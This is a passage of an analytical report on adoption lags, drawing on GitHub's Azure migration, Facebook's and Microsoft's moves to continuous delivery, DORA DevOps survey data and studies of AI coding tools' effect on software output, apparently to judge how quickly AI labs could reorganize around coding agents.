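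The repositories GitHub has yet to move to Azure are among its busiest, and their move is held up because GitHub's design locks a whole repository while saving a change. Saving a change takes several exchanges between GitHub's data centers and the Azure region, which are about 1,600 kilometers apart, and according to ServerNews each round trip takes 25 milliseconds. If a change needs four round trips, the travel time alone is 100 milliseconds, so the repository can accept at most ten changes a second, however many servers GitHub adds.

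GitHub's solution is to lock only the branch that someone is changing, so that people and agents working on different branches no longer wait for one another. In internal tests, this allowed three to four times as many changes to different branches. GitHub had chosen to move its data and services first and redesign the storage system afterwards, but it cannot finish moving its busiest repositories without the redesign.

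### What common ownership shows about the labs

GitHub moved faster than Netflix, going from its first copy of a repository in Azure to serving most of its reads there in about a year. The work was urgent because GitHub was running out of room. Microsoft's ownership probably helped once the work began, but it had not prompted GitHub to move its core service in the seven years before that.

Azure also could not supply all the capacity GitHub needed. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*, reported in June that Microsoft had asked Amazon, its main rival in cloud services, for more. GitHub had said in April that it was working toward using several clouds, and by September it was moving some services to other clouds, according to The Stack.

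These two cases suggest that being owned by the company that built a tool is not enough to make a firm adopt it faster. They are a weaker test of the premise about AI labs, because the engineers at LinkedIn and GitHub did not build Azure and could not easily change it to suit their needs, as a lab's engineers can with a coding agent.

### Cloud use across firms

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, has the best simple measure of how fast ordinary firms took up the cloud. It regularly asks a representative sample of businesses with at least ten employees whether they pay for cloud services. The share that did rose from 19 percent in 2014 to 45 percent in 2023. Britain left the union during that period, but its departure did not change the sample enough to explain the increase.

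More than half of these businesses were therefore not paying for any cloud service 17 years after Amazon began renting out servers. Most of them are not software companies, so they are a low standard for comparison with a lab. The survey also counts a firm that rents only email and file storage as a user, so it shows little more than when firms first used the cloud.

### Copying and rebuilding

The four companies reached the stages of adjustment at very different times.

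| Company | First use | General use | Reorganized work | Output gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | After August 2008 | By the end of 2014 | By January 2016 | Gradual, alongside the rebuild |
| Evernote | About October 2016 | About December 2016 | No sign of it | Unclear |
| LinkedIn | By June 2022, for some tasks | Not by December 2023 | Not by December 2023 | None from the shelved move |
| GitHub | August 2025, for repositories | About July 2026, for reads | Under way | More capacity, but continuing outages |

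Copying is quick because a company can plan it in advance, divide it into batches and check each batch against the original. It mainly adds capacity, which can be valuable. On August 6, 2026, GitHub's automation service, Actions, broke down for more than ten hours. A component at the center of the failure was still in GitHub's own data centers, which the company gave as one reason it had run short of capacity.

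Another outage, on August 17, lasted nearly eight hours and led to a dispute about whether a lack of capacity was to blame. Tsai (2026) quotes both sides in *GitHub Outage*. Vlad Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, called the August 17 outage and another recent one capacity failures, because monthly commits (saved changes to code) had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who had worked on the same problem at Google, replied that no system has infinite capacity. He thought the real fault was that GitHub's system collapsed under too much demand instead of turning away the least important requests.

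GitHub's own analysis gives Forero Cuervo a good deal of support. A new peak in traffic overloaded the machines in one data center, but one component also failed to scale up as it should have, and faulty software made the overload worse by repeating failed requests. Three days later, a service that was already in the cloud had problems too, after a region of its cloud database failed at the provider's end. GitHub tried to switch to another region, but a storage setting interfered, and some customers saw outdated information about their agents' tasks for much of the next ten hours.

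Netflix designed its new systems for such failures. The systems kept spare copies of each part and could drop less important functions under strain. Netflix also tested them regularly with programs called the Simian Army, which deliberately disabled parts of the live service. Renting servers made this affordable, but the reliability came from the redesign. Faster releases likewise depended on separate services and independent teams. Even the lower costs came partly from the redesign, because adding and removing servers can save money only if a company's software can run on a changing number of them.

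The evidence that rebuilding brought most of the gains therefore depends heavily on Netflix, which reported its own success and can't be compared with a similar company that just copied its existing systems to the cloud. GitHub is a useful check because it is copying its systems first and rebuilding them afterward. It gained capacity within months, but the extra servers did not bring the reliability it wanted, so it is now splitting up its monolith and redesigning its storage. By June 2026, a separate service was already handling all pull request views by signed-out users.

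A software team can adopt coding agents in either of these ways. Giving every programmer an agent while planning, reviewing and releasing as before is the equivalent of copying, and a company can do it in weeks. Netflix's experience suggests that even skilled engineers under competitive pressure may need years to change how they plan, review and release software. But coding agents can rewrite programs, which rented servers could not, so the part of Netflix's seven years spent writing software should be much shorter for a company adjusting to agents today, whether or not it is an AI lab. The time spent deciding which team owns what, and who may release a change without asking, will probably not shrink as much.

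## Continuous delivery at Facebook and Microsoft

Facebook took a year, from April 2016 to April 2017, to go from releasing its website's code on a schedule to releasing it every few hours. Microsoft's developer tools division took almost six years to make a comparable change, although it makes testing and release tools for other companies. Microsoft's online service was on a three-week release schedule within about a year of the decision to go faster, but the division then spent five more years replacing tests and changing jobs that had suited a release every two or three years.

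### How a change reaches users

In continuous delivery, a programmer makes a small change, a colleague reviews it and automated tests check it. Unit tests, the fastest kind, check one piece of code on its own in a fraction of a second. Functional tests are slower because they run larger parts of the program together with components such as a database. A change that passes joins the main version of the program, which all the programmers share.

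Facebook then releases each new version of its website in stages, according to its paper *Rapid release at massive scale*. Employees get the version first, then it goes to 2 percent of the live site, and then to everyone, all within a few hours. Engineers can stop the release if alerts show a problem. They can also put a new feature behind a feature flag, a switch that hides it from users even though its code is already on the servers. If the feature causes trouble later, the team can turn it off without rushing out a new version.

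Small releases make faults easier to find. Suppose one change in a thousand has a serious fault that the tests miss. A release of 100 changes will have no such faults about 90 percent of the time, and when something does break, engineers have only 100 changes to check. A release of 10,000 changes will have about ten such faults, and engineers have to search among 10,000 changes for each one.

Continuous delivery depends on fast, reliable tests. Tests that take a day to run can't check every change before it joins the main version, and programmers soon learn to ignore tests that fail at random.

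Programmers also have to find ways to make big changes in small steps. *Development and Deployment at Facebook* (Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck, 2013) describes how the company moved database tables with hundreds of billions of rows to a new storage format. Engineers first routed all access to the data through a single piece of code. They changed that code to write every new record to both the old store and the new one, while a background job copied the existing data. Then they had the program read from both stores and compare the results. They switched to the new store only once they trusted it, and could keep the old one in case of trouble.

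Programmers also have to change how they work. They add their code to the main version every few days instead of working for months on a separate copy. They also stay on hand when their code goes live, which used to be the job of the operations staff who keep a site running.

*10 deploys per day*, a June 2009 conference talk about the photo-sharing site Flickr, described a vicious circle between programmers and operations staff at other companies (Allspaw and Hammond, 2009). Operations staff refuse changes because the site keeps breaking, it breaks because nobody tells them what is changing, and nobody tells them because they always refuse. Flickr released its whole site ten times on a normal day (Data Center Knowledge, 2009). Jez Humble and David Farley's 2010 book *Continuous Delivery* popularized the name for this practice. By 2016, Amazon, Google and Netflix were also releasing many small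 updates this way, according to Savor, Douglas and colleagues (2016).

### Facebook outgrows its schedule

Facebook released code often from its early years. In March 2009, it told its engineers that a change could reach 175 million people in less than 60 minutes (Facebook, 2009). Engineers had to follow the release of their own code, and the company considered their work only half done when they submitted it.

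When Feitelson and colleagues studied Facebook, it had about 1,000 engineers writing code, three release engineers and no separate testers. It released thousands of changes every Tuesday and a smaller batch twice a day on other workdays. Employees tested the newest version by using it at work, so the number of testers grew with the company. Everyone who had contributed to a release had to be online while it went out. Software contacted them automatically and, at least in the daily releases, removed the changes of any engineer who didn't respond.

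Facebook's release engineers kept a private record of how often each person's code had caused problems. They called it "push karma" and examined the work of people with bad karma more closely. Some internet companies let engineers release code whenever they thought it was ready. Facebook chose not to, because it held so much personal data that a mistake could expose private information.

Facebook kept this system until the batches of changes got too big. By 2016 it was making three scheduled releases a day, and its engineers were adding more than 1,000 changes a day to the main version, at least twice as many as in the earlier study. The weekly release sometimes contained 10,000 changes, and the company decided that coordinating it by hand was unsustainable.

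In April 2016 Facebook decided to release directly from the main version of its code. It tried the new system on half its employees, then on 0.1 percent, 1 percent and 10 percent of the website's traffic. It switched all its web servers over three days in April 2017. Since then it has released tens to hundreds of changes every few hours. To make the change, Facebook had to improve its tools for releasing and reviewing code, its testing systems, and the way it managed server capacity and traffic.

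Facebook could do this in a year largely because it already had most of what continuous delivery requires. It had staged releases, feature flags, a large set of automated tests and engineers who supported their own code. The main remaining tasks were to make its tools handle more frequent releases and to drop the weekly deadline.

The new system removed the need for most emergency fixes, since an urgent change could go out with the next ordinary release. Engineers also learned within hours how their code behaved, whereas before they might have waited a week. Facebook did not publish an estimate of how much more work engineers finished as a result. On its mobile apps, which had also moved to more frequent releases, output per engineer stayed constant from 2012 to 2016 as the teams grew. The main benefit may therefore have been preventing a slowdown as the company grew.

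### Microsoft's three-week releases

Microsoft's Developer Division makes Visual Studio, a program for writing software, and Team Foundation Server, which teams use to manage their code, bugs and tests. More than 3,500 engineers contributed to a major release, according to *Lessons Learned at Microsoft Developer Division* (2012). Customers installed the products on their own machines.

The division had already reorganized once, with mixed results. Before starting on the 2008 version of Visual Studio, it set aside time to fix old bugs and remove unreliable tests. That version had 2,000 known bugs at its first public test, compared with 30,000 for the 2005 version at the same point. After this success, many managers moved to other jobs, and the division skipped the cleanup before the next version. Its tests became outdated, teams broke one another's code, and the 2010 version was somewhat delayed.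 An organization can evidently reach the stage of reorganized work and then slip back when people forget why they changed.

In the summer of 2010 the division began trying to run Team Foundation Server as an online service on Azure. Within a few months it had shown that this was possible, and it deployed the first version in April 2011. At first it updated the service every four to six months. In Microsoft's *TFS Shipping Cadence* (2012), Brian Harry, the vice president in charge, recalls that his team spent months debating slightly faster schedules, such as a major release every year with minor ones in between. The team then decided to start from its goal and work out what reaching it would take.

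A Microsoft division set a goal of weekly releases in late summer 2011 and gradually shortened the interval between releases. It stopped at three weeks because its programmers already planned their work in three-week cycles. Aaron Bjork, a manager there, argued that people put off difficult work unless they have to ship at the end of every cycle. "You can't cheat shipping," he said in Harrison (2018), *How Microsoft Does DevOps*. The division had also tried five ordinary cycles followed by one for fixing bugs, according to DotNetCurry's *Microsoft's Devops story*. One team kept its bugs under control throughout, but another kept adding features and left its bugs for the final cycle.

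The faster schedule soon exposed problems. In late 2012, the division released its first quarterly update for customers who ran the server themselves, and the update needed two rounds of fixes. In Microsoft's *Retrospective on TFS 2012 Update 1* (2013), Harry attributed the most serious problem to a large restructuring of the program that his team had not tested well enough. Customers had no real chance to try the update before its release, and he conceded that three weeks of final testing had probably been too short.

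A worse failure followed in November 2013, when Microsoft announced that the online service was no longer a preview. The team turned on all the hidden features that morning. Guckenheimer (2015) recounts in *Visual Studio Online* that the service passed a million users, failed for about nine hours and then failed twice more. In IT Revolution's *The 10 Year Microsoft Journey* (2014), he explained that the team had not properly tested the service under heavy load and had run into a little-known limit on one of its queues. Microsoft then put reliability work ahead of new features. It also moved from one data center to several, so it could try each new version in one place first.

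Guckenheimer said that hosting the product in the cloud took months but turning it into a real cloud service took many years. Similarly, Evernote's move took much less time than Netflix's rebuild.

### Replacing 27,000 tests

By early 2015 testing was one of the biggest obstacles left. Testers had spent eight years writing tens of thousands of tests for code that developers had written. Many of the tests operated the program through its screens, as a user would, so a cosmetic change could break them. These tests were also full of fixed pauses to let screens load. A full run took most of a day, according to Microsoft's *How we approach testing VSTS to enable continuous delivery* (2017). People then spent hours working out which failures were real, and days or weeks repairing tests that a legitimate change had broken.

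According to Microsoft's *Moving TFS to cloud cadence and Visual Studio Online* (2015), the division had merged its developers and testers into one group in about October 2014, and everyone now wrote both code and tests. The team left the old tests running at first and concentrated on making unit tests easy to write. Once it had enough unit tests, it ran them all on every pull request. It began writing new functional tests in earnest only later, and it deleted many old tests that were no longer useful without replacing them.

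Microsoft's *Shift testing left with unit tests* reports 27,000 old tests in cycle 78 and none in cycle 120, a span of 42 three-week cycles, or 126 weeks. Harry (2016), in *Team Services update*, wrote on May 9, 2016 that his team was finishing the release of its work from cycle 99, which puts cycle 78 in about February 2015 and cycle 120 in about July 2017. Those dates fit Harry's estimate in late June 2017 that the change was 95 percent complete.

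Progress was uneven. The team still had 14,000 old tests in cycle 101, more than halfway through. In cycle 110 the count jumped from 2,100 to 3,800 because the team found old tests that had been running untracked.

By the end, Microsoft could run 60,000 unit tests in less than six minutes. With that many tests, even if each failed by chance only once in 100,000 runs, about 45 percent of full runs would fail. The team also ran its functional tests around the clock on versions of the program that had already passed, to find unreliable tests. When a test failed, the system switched it off until someone fixed it, which took 3.75 days on average. A few of these failures were caused by real faults in the product.

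Harry called the project "a massive investment". Many teams worked on it in every cycle, and in some cycles it was most of what a team did. After 18 months, he began pressing to know when it would end.

### Microsoft's output during the change

Microsoft lists the new features in each release of the service. Borton counts 58 features in 2013, 65 in 2014, 111 in 2015, 262 in 2016 and 364 in 2017.

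Harry called 2014 the "lost year" but didn't explain why in writing. The reliability work after the November outage is a likely cause, and merging the developers and testers late in the year may have contributed. The pattern resembles a J-curve, except that output stalled instead of falling. Output then rose more than fivefold in three years, while the team was also replacing its tests. As at Netflix, much of the gain came before the reorganization was complete.

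Feature counts are a rough measure of output, because one item may be a checkbox and another a whole new tool. A team that releases more often may also list smaller items. Some of the increase may come from extra staff, so the increase doesn't show that each engineer produced five times as much.

### The dates compared

Facebook appears twice in the table because its early schedule of frequent releases and its later switch to near-continuous release were separate adjustments.

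| Case | First use | General use | Reorganized work | Output gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, scheduled releases | By 2007 | By March 2009 | No separate step | Output grew with the number of engineers |
| Facebook, near-continuous release | After April 2016 | April 2017 | April 2017, for the website | Fewer emergency fixes; no figure for finished work |
| Microsoft's online service | Fall 2011 | By August 2012 | About July 2017 | Mostly 2015 to 2017 |

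If the dates for reorganized work mark 95 percent of the adjustment, τ in the illustrative model was about four months for Facebook's switch and just under two years for Microsoft's. The comparison makes Facebook look more adaptable than it was, because it already had short release cycles and had much less to change. But a young AI lab could start with the same advantage.

### Skill, size and toolmaking

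Both companies employed thousands of skilled programmers, so general technical skill can't explain why one took so much longer. More specific skills mattered. At Microsoft, dedicated testers used to write most of the tests, and many developers had never learned to write unit tests. Facebook put new engineers through a six-week course that encouraged them to submit code as soon as possible, partly so they would stop being afraid to release it.

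Facebook's small size mattered mostly at the beginning, when a handful of engineers set up a light release process. The company kept much of that process as it grew. It had thousands of engineers by the time it made the final switch to continuous delivery, and this growth forced the change. According to Vanian (2017), Chuck Rossi, who oversaw large release projects, said Facebook had used techniques typical of startups a fraction of its size. A large company can therefore change its release process quickly if it already has suitable habits.

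At Microsoft, size probably did slow the adjustment. The service had about 800 people in up to 40 teams by 2018, and the teams replaced their tests at different times. Harry believed that changing everything at once would have failed, so he changed one or two main practices at a time. This was probably sensible, but it made the adjustment take longer.

Making the tools helped Microsoft less than one might expect. The division used its own products every day and could test new features before customers got them, but it still had to wait for some features. It began organizing its plans as a hierarchy in the 2005 version of Team Foundation Server, but the product did not properly support hierarchies until the 2010 version. The division had also built the testing system behind the 27,000 old tests, so its earlier toolmaking had created some of the work. In 2017 Harry planned to build the new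 testing process into the product so that customers could adopt it more easily than his own team had.

Facebook's experience better supports the case for toolmaking. The company said it could speed up website releases partly because it controlled all the underlying software and could build or improve whatever tools it needed. Its mobile apps depended more on outside tools that made rapid releases difficult. Facebook wrote many tools of its own for the apps and went from releasing them every four weeks to every week, but had gone no further by 2017.

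Control over where software runs may matter as much as control over the tools. Microsoft's team updated its online service every three weeks but updated the version on customers' machines only about every three months, although both came from the same code. AI labs can update their internal systems whenever they choose, but so can any ordinary software company that runs its own online service.

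## DevOps across the software industry

Facebook and Microsoft described their own changes in detail, but most software companies never do. Surveys by DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) cover thousands of teams in many industries. By the end of 2013, most respondents worked in organizations that were adopting DevOps or already had. In 2024, only about a fifth of respondents were in the group that released software fastest and most reliably, and that share had not clearly risen since 2019.

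DevOps became a movement in 2009, after the talk about Flickr and a conference in Ghent later that year. Puppet Labs, which made server management software, began surveying people about DevOps in 2011. According to DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2024*, the researcher Nicole Forsgren joined the survey for its 2014 edition, which DORA counts as its first. She founded DORA in 2016 with Jez Humble and Gene Kim, and Google Cloud bought it in late 2018.

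Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* drew on a December 2013 survey of more than 9,200 people in 110 countries. Of these, 57 percent said they were implementing DevOps practices or already had, and 16 percent worked in a DevOps department. The share working in such teams reached 27 percent in Puppet and DORA's *2017 State of DevOps Report* and stayed there for the next two years. Humble objected that a separate DevOps department adds another barrier between programmers and operations staff, when the aim was to remove the existing one. The number of DevOps teams is therefore evidence of how far the idea had spread, but not of how many companies had reorganized their work.

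### The four delivery measures

DORA asks about the main application or service that each respondent works on. Release frequency is how often the team puts new code into use. Lead time is how long a change takes from a programmer's commit to the live product. The change failure rate is the share of changes that cause an outage or another problem that needs a prompt fix. Recovery time is how long the team takes to restore service after a failure.

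DORA measures speed by release frequency and lead time, and stability by failure rate and recovery time. Its best-known finding is that the fastest teams also tend to be the most stable. In DORA's *Accelerate* (2018), the best teams released several times a day, with lead and recovery times under an hour and a failure rate of at most 15 percent. The worst teams typically took one to six months to release a change, and about half their changes failed.

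These measures describe how well a team releases software, which is only part of its output. Lead time is counted from when a programmer commits the code, so a team that debates a feature for six months and then releases it within an hour of the commit has a lead time of an hour. How people spent their time is a better indicator of output in the 2018 survey. The best teams spent 50 percent of their time on new work, two-thirds more than the 30 percent spent by the worst. DORA also found that the best teams were 1.53 times as likely to meet or exceed their organizations' goals, but respondents judged this themselves.

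### How DORA groups teams

DORA uses cluster analysis, a statistical method, to group respondents with similar answers. Each year's answers, rather than preset thresholds, determine how many groups there are and what a typical member of each looks like. DORA then names the groups, usually elite, high, medium and low.

DORA's names for its performance groups can involve a judgment. In 2024, teams in the "high" group typically released between once a day and once a week, and 20 percent of their changes failed. Teams in the "medium" group released less often, between once a week and once a month, but 10 percent of their changes failed. DORA acknowledged that which is better depends on the application. If it had reversed the names, the "high" share that year would have been 35 percent instead of 22.

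### The elite group from 2018 to 2024

DORA first identified an elite group in 2018 and did not publish a survey report in 2020. The last column shows the typical time from commit to release in each year's best group.

| Year | Respondents | Elite | High | Medium | Low | Lead time of the best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Nearly 1,900 | 7% | 48%, including elite | 37% | 15% | Under an hour |
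| 2019 | Almost 1,000 | 20% | 23% | 44% | 12% | Under a day |
| 2021 | 1,200 | 26% | 40% | 28% | 7% | Under an hour |
| 2022 | About 1,350 | No such group | 11% | 69% | 19% | A day to a week |
| 2023 | About 3,000 | 18% | 31% | 33% | 17% | Under a day |
| 2024 | Nearly 3,000 | 19% | 22% | 35% | 25% | Under a day |

The share of respondents in the elite group almost tripled between 2018 and 2019, which DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) took as a sign that excellence was within reach of more teams. But the group's typical lead time rose from under an hour to under a day, so it may have grown partly because it now included slower teams. The elite and high groups together shrank from 48 percent of respondents to 43 percent.

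In 2021 the elite and high groups together made up two-thirds of respondents, and DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2021* (2021) concluded that the industry was still accelerating. Much of the increase in their share came from the high group, whose typical member released between once a week and once a month, a rate that had been typical of the medium group in 2019. DORA also noted that elite lead times had improved to under an hour since 2019, but the best groups in 2017 and 2018 had already reported lead times that short.

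The elite group then disappeared for a year. In DORA's *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (2022), three groups fitted the survey answers better than four, and the best of them performed worse than the previous year's elite. DORA suggested that the pandemic might have kept teams from learning from one another, though it had no data to test this. DZone's *The New DevOps Performance Clusters* suggested two other possibilities, that the elite teams had been absorbed into the high group or that a different mix of people had answered.

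A second analysis of the same 2022 answers supports the idea that elite teams still existed. DORA grouped respondents in a way that also considered how reliably their services ran, and 17 percent fell into a group it called "Flowing". The typical member of this group released several times a day, with a lead time under a day, a recovery time under an hour and a failure rate of at most 15 percent. The typical elite respondent gave the same answers in 2019. If the Flowing group stands in for the missing elite group, the top group's share from 2019 onward was 20, 26, 17, 18 and 19 percent.

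### Weaknesses as evidence on lags

DORA's respondents are not a random sample, so its figures could be off by more than the usual margin of error, which is about 2.5 percentage points for a share of 20 percent among 1,000 respondents. DORA recruits mainly through mailing lists, social media and, at least in 2018, its sponsors' contacts, and it asks people to pass the survey on. In 2018 it acknowledged that this probably limited its sample to teams that already knew about DevOps. By 2024 it was also using a paid panel, and it found no major differences between its respondents and those of a Stack Overflow survey of more than 90,000 developers. This suggests that its respondents' mix of jobs and countries is not unusual, but people who care about DevOps may still be more likely to answer.

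Survey answers also vary with the respondent's seniority. Puppet's *2018 State of DevOps Report*, a separate survey, found that 64 percent of top executives believed security teams were involved in designing and deploying technology, compared with 39 percent of people on the teams. Top executives made up 4 percent of DORA's respondents in 2019 and 9 percent in 2021, which may have slightly inflated the 2021 results.

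The biggest problem for measuring lags is that DORA surveys a new set of people each time instead of following the same companies. The elite share can rise because teams improve, because new teams start out with modern methods, or because different people answer. A startup that has rented servers and automated its tests from the beginning has no old process to replace, so it can join the elite group without adjusting. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* (2023) advises that the best comparisons follow the same application over time.

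In the 2014 report, organizations that had practiced DevOps for longer performed better. The benefits may take time to arrive, or organizations where DevOps failed may have given it up, leaving mostly successes among the long-term users.

The same report did look at company results over three years, using the 355 publicly traded companies among the employers that about 1,000 respondents named. Market value grew 50 percent more at companies with high-performing IT teams than at those with low-performing teams. Puppet Labs called the finding preliminary. It measured the teams' performance only once, so the result doesn't show whether better software delivery raised a company's value or successful companies could afford better delivery.

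One case in the 2017 report concerns change within a single organization. The group that writes the software inside HP's LaserJet printers invested heavily in automated testing, and the time it had for new features rose by 700 percent. Few teams could gain as much, because an eightfold increase is possible only if new features had taken up an eighth of the group's time or less. Puppet and DORA do not give dates for the change, so Microsoft's count of its old tests is still better evidence of the length of a lag than anything in these surveys.

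Even so, the results suggest that many teams changed more slowly than the fast cases. DevOps was in use by 2009, and most people in a sample that probably favored it were adopting it by the end of 2013. More than ten years later, a quarter of respondents typically released no more than once a month, and 40 percent of their changes failed. Some of these teams may have had little reason to change. In 2022, for example, DORA thought the slowest group might be maintaining products that were still useful but no longer under active development.

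### The J-curve in manual work

DORA found its evidence for a J-curve by asking how much work teams still did by hand. The 2018 figures are medians. Configuration means setting up servers and other systems, and change approval means getting permission to release.

| Share of work done by hand, 2018 | Elite | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 5% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Testing | 10% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
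| Releases | 5% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Change approval | 10% | 30% | 75% | 40% |

Medium performers did much more testing and approval by hand than low performers, although one would expect manual work to fall steadily from the low group to the elite. DORA explained this as a stage that teams pass through. A team first automates whatever is easiest and soon sees results. The automation then creates more testing, which people do by hand. The team also runs into technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts in old code that make every change harder. It responds with more manual checks and approvals, which slow it down. The team reaches high performance only if it keeps working on the underlying problems.

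If a team automates part of its work and goes from 10 changes a week to 30, but each change still takes two hours to test by hand, testing grows from 20 hours a week to 60. Testing becomes the new bottleneck, and the team may look busier without releasing much more. Coding agents could similarly create a bottleneck at any step that people still do themselves, such as code review.

The later turn toward caution doesn't seem to help much, though it is understandable. In 2018, about 5 percent of teams released no more than once a month to allow time for careful checks. Fewer of their changes failed than in the low-performing group, but they took one to six months to recover fully from a failure, longer than any other group. DORA found in 2019 that heavy approval processes, such as review boards, were associated with slower and less stable delivery.

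The J-curve is still a conjecture about how teams develop. DORA compared different teams at one point in time and did not show that the medium performers had once been low performers. They might always have worked in cautious organizations that insist on approvals, which would also fit their low failure rate. When the pattern first appeared in 2017, Puppet and DORA called it a temporary stage based on "anecdotal experience" with teams. The details also varied, with medium performers doing more of their releases and approvals by hand in 2017, but more of their testing and approvals in 2018.

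The 2018 figures also don't show a drop in output. Medium performers spent 40 percent of their time on new work, compared with 30 percent for low performers, and recovered from failures faster. But in the middle of the curve, people did a larger share of certain tasks by hand. DORA's diagram shows the order of the stages but not their length, so it can't provide a value of τ for the illustrative model.

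In a 2022 survey, DORA studied site reliability engineering, Google's approach to keeping services running, which relies on explicit reliability targets and automation. Teams that had adopted only a little of it were no better at meeting their targets, but beyond a certain point, further adoption was associated with much better results. By 2024 DORA was telling readers to expect performance to drop at first when they adopted DevOps, site reliability engineering or shared internal platforms for developers. This makes it more plausible that the benefits are generally delayed, though these surveys also don't follow teams through the change. Microsoft's online service, where output stalled in 2014 and then rose, is a more direct example.

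### Company size and industry

DORA's 2019 survey gives some support to the premise that small organizations adjust faster. It found that companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse than smaller ones. DORA thought the likely causes were heavy processes and controls, and tightly coupled software, in which one team can't change its part without affecting others. In 2024, DORA also found that people at larger organizations relied less on AI.

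If those are the causes, a large company can avoid much of the disadvantage. In 2017 the strongest predictor of continuous delivery was whether teams and services could make and release changes independently. Netflix gained that independence by splitting up its monolith, and DORA noted in 2018 that Netflix and Google were each releasing thousands of times a day across hundreds of services. A small lab whose teams all had to change the same tightly coupled program could lose the advantage of being small.

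Being a technology company made little difference to performance. DORA found no significant effect of industry in 2018, and in 2019 the only exception was retail, which did better than the rest. In 2024 DORA again found fast and slow teams in every industry, including regulated ones such as banking and government.

The surveys could have missed small differences between industries. Only about 120 of the 2019 respondents worked in financial services, compared with about 380 in technology. The survey also compares software teams with other software teams, so the respondents at a bank are mostly technical people too. And it measures how well teams performed in a given year, not how quickly they reached that level. Still, a large advantage for technology companies should have shown up in at least one of these surveys. Its absence counts against the idea that AI labs will adjust quickly just because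 they are technology companies. It also means that a fair comparison for a lab could include the best software teams at a bank or a retailer.

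## AI coding tools at ordinary software companies

Nearly all programmers now use AI at work. In 2025 DORA put the share at 90 percent, and DX, a company that measures developer productivity, found that 92.6 percent of 121,000 developers used an AI coding tool at least monthly, as Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey used AI every day. The monthly figure includes both developers who accept a few suggested lines and those who run several agents all day.

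Ordinary software companies can buy many of the same agents the labs use. If the labs adjust faster, these companies should take longer to produce finished software with the same tools.

### From code to releases

The broadest evidence comes from public projects on GitHub. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers there between 2022 and 2026, spanning three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which arrived with GitHub Copilot in June 2022, suggests code as a developer types. Coding agents that work under a developer's supervision, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, followed in early 2025. From May 2025, developers could also give an autonomous agent a whole task and get back a finished pull request.

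People often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make almost any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. They also ran the same comparison for two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, but developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a lasting 23 percent rise in commits. Differences in who adopts new tools may therefore explain some of the gains below, but probably not most of them.

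The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column combines the three generations.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
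| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not given | 1.3 times |

A developer with all these tools changes 17 times as many lines of code but makes only 30 percent more releases. Some of the extra lines are probably padding, since agents tend to write longer code than people do. The estimate for releases is also uncertain. Among the individual supervised agents, only Claude Code showed a clear gain in releases, of 29 percent. Copilot's agent and OpenAI's Codex showed almost none, with margins of error of roughly 16 and 8 percentage points, respectively. Releases also rose gradually after adoption, so 30 weeks may be too short to show the full effect.

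The averages may overstate the gain for full-time programmers. Supervised agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers but by only 62 percent among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21 commits a week.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of bottlenecks. Software passes through a series of steps, from lines of code to releases, and at each step people have to add effort of their own, such as checking the work or deciding what to include. If the output of one step rises by a factor A and people's effort at the next step stays the same, the output of that next step rises by a factor

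B = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly a step depends on what arrives from the previous one, and σ is how easily extra incoming work can replace human effort. Autocomplete helps only with the first step, so its results give the cleanest estimates, about 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ. Because σ is so far below 1, a large increase in new code is of little use without more people to check it.

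With these values, autocomplete's gain in lines of code should yield 54 percent more files, 30 percent more commits and 9 percent more releases, close to what the developers achieved. Even infinitely fast code writing would raise releases by only 9 percent. Agents do better because they also help with later steps, such as preparing pull requests. The formula also assumes that nobody moves from writing code to reviewing and releasing it, so it describes a company that has the tool but hasn't yet reorganized.

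The gains shrink further before they reach users. Apple's App Store added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Total downloads of new apps did not grow in Google's or Chrome's stores either. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people don't have time to find them.

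Their study follows individuals working in public, and it misses the private code and internal software that make up much of what companies produce.

### Doubling output at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. He et al. obtained the company's records on condition that they not name it, and followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

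The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. It encouraged experiments with AI and did not limit spending on the tools. Because of this, he and his colleagues think its results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. This also makes it one of the fairest companies to compare with a lab.

Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many, so the company reached its target in the tenth month after the announcement. New hires don't explain the increase, because the 246 developers active in both periods raised their output by slightly more.

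AI's share of the increase is less certain. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, output rose by a factor of 1.46. Most of the remaining increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. It could reflect better models and automated reviewers, or something unrelated to AI. AI probably multiplied pull requests by between about 1.5 and 2.1.

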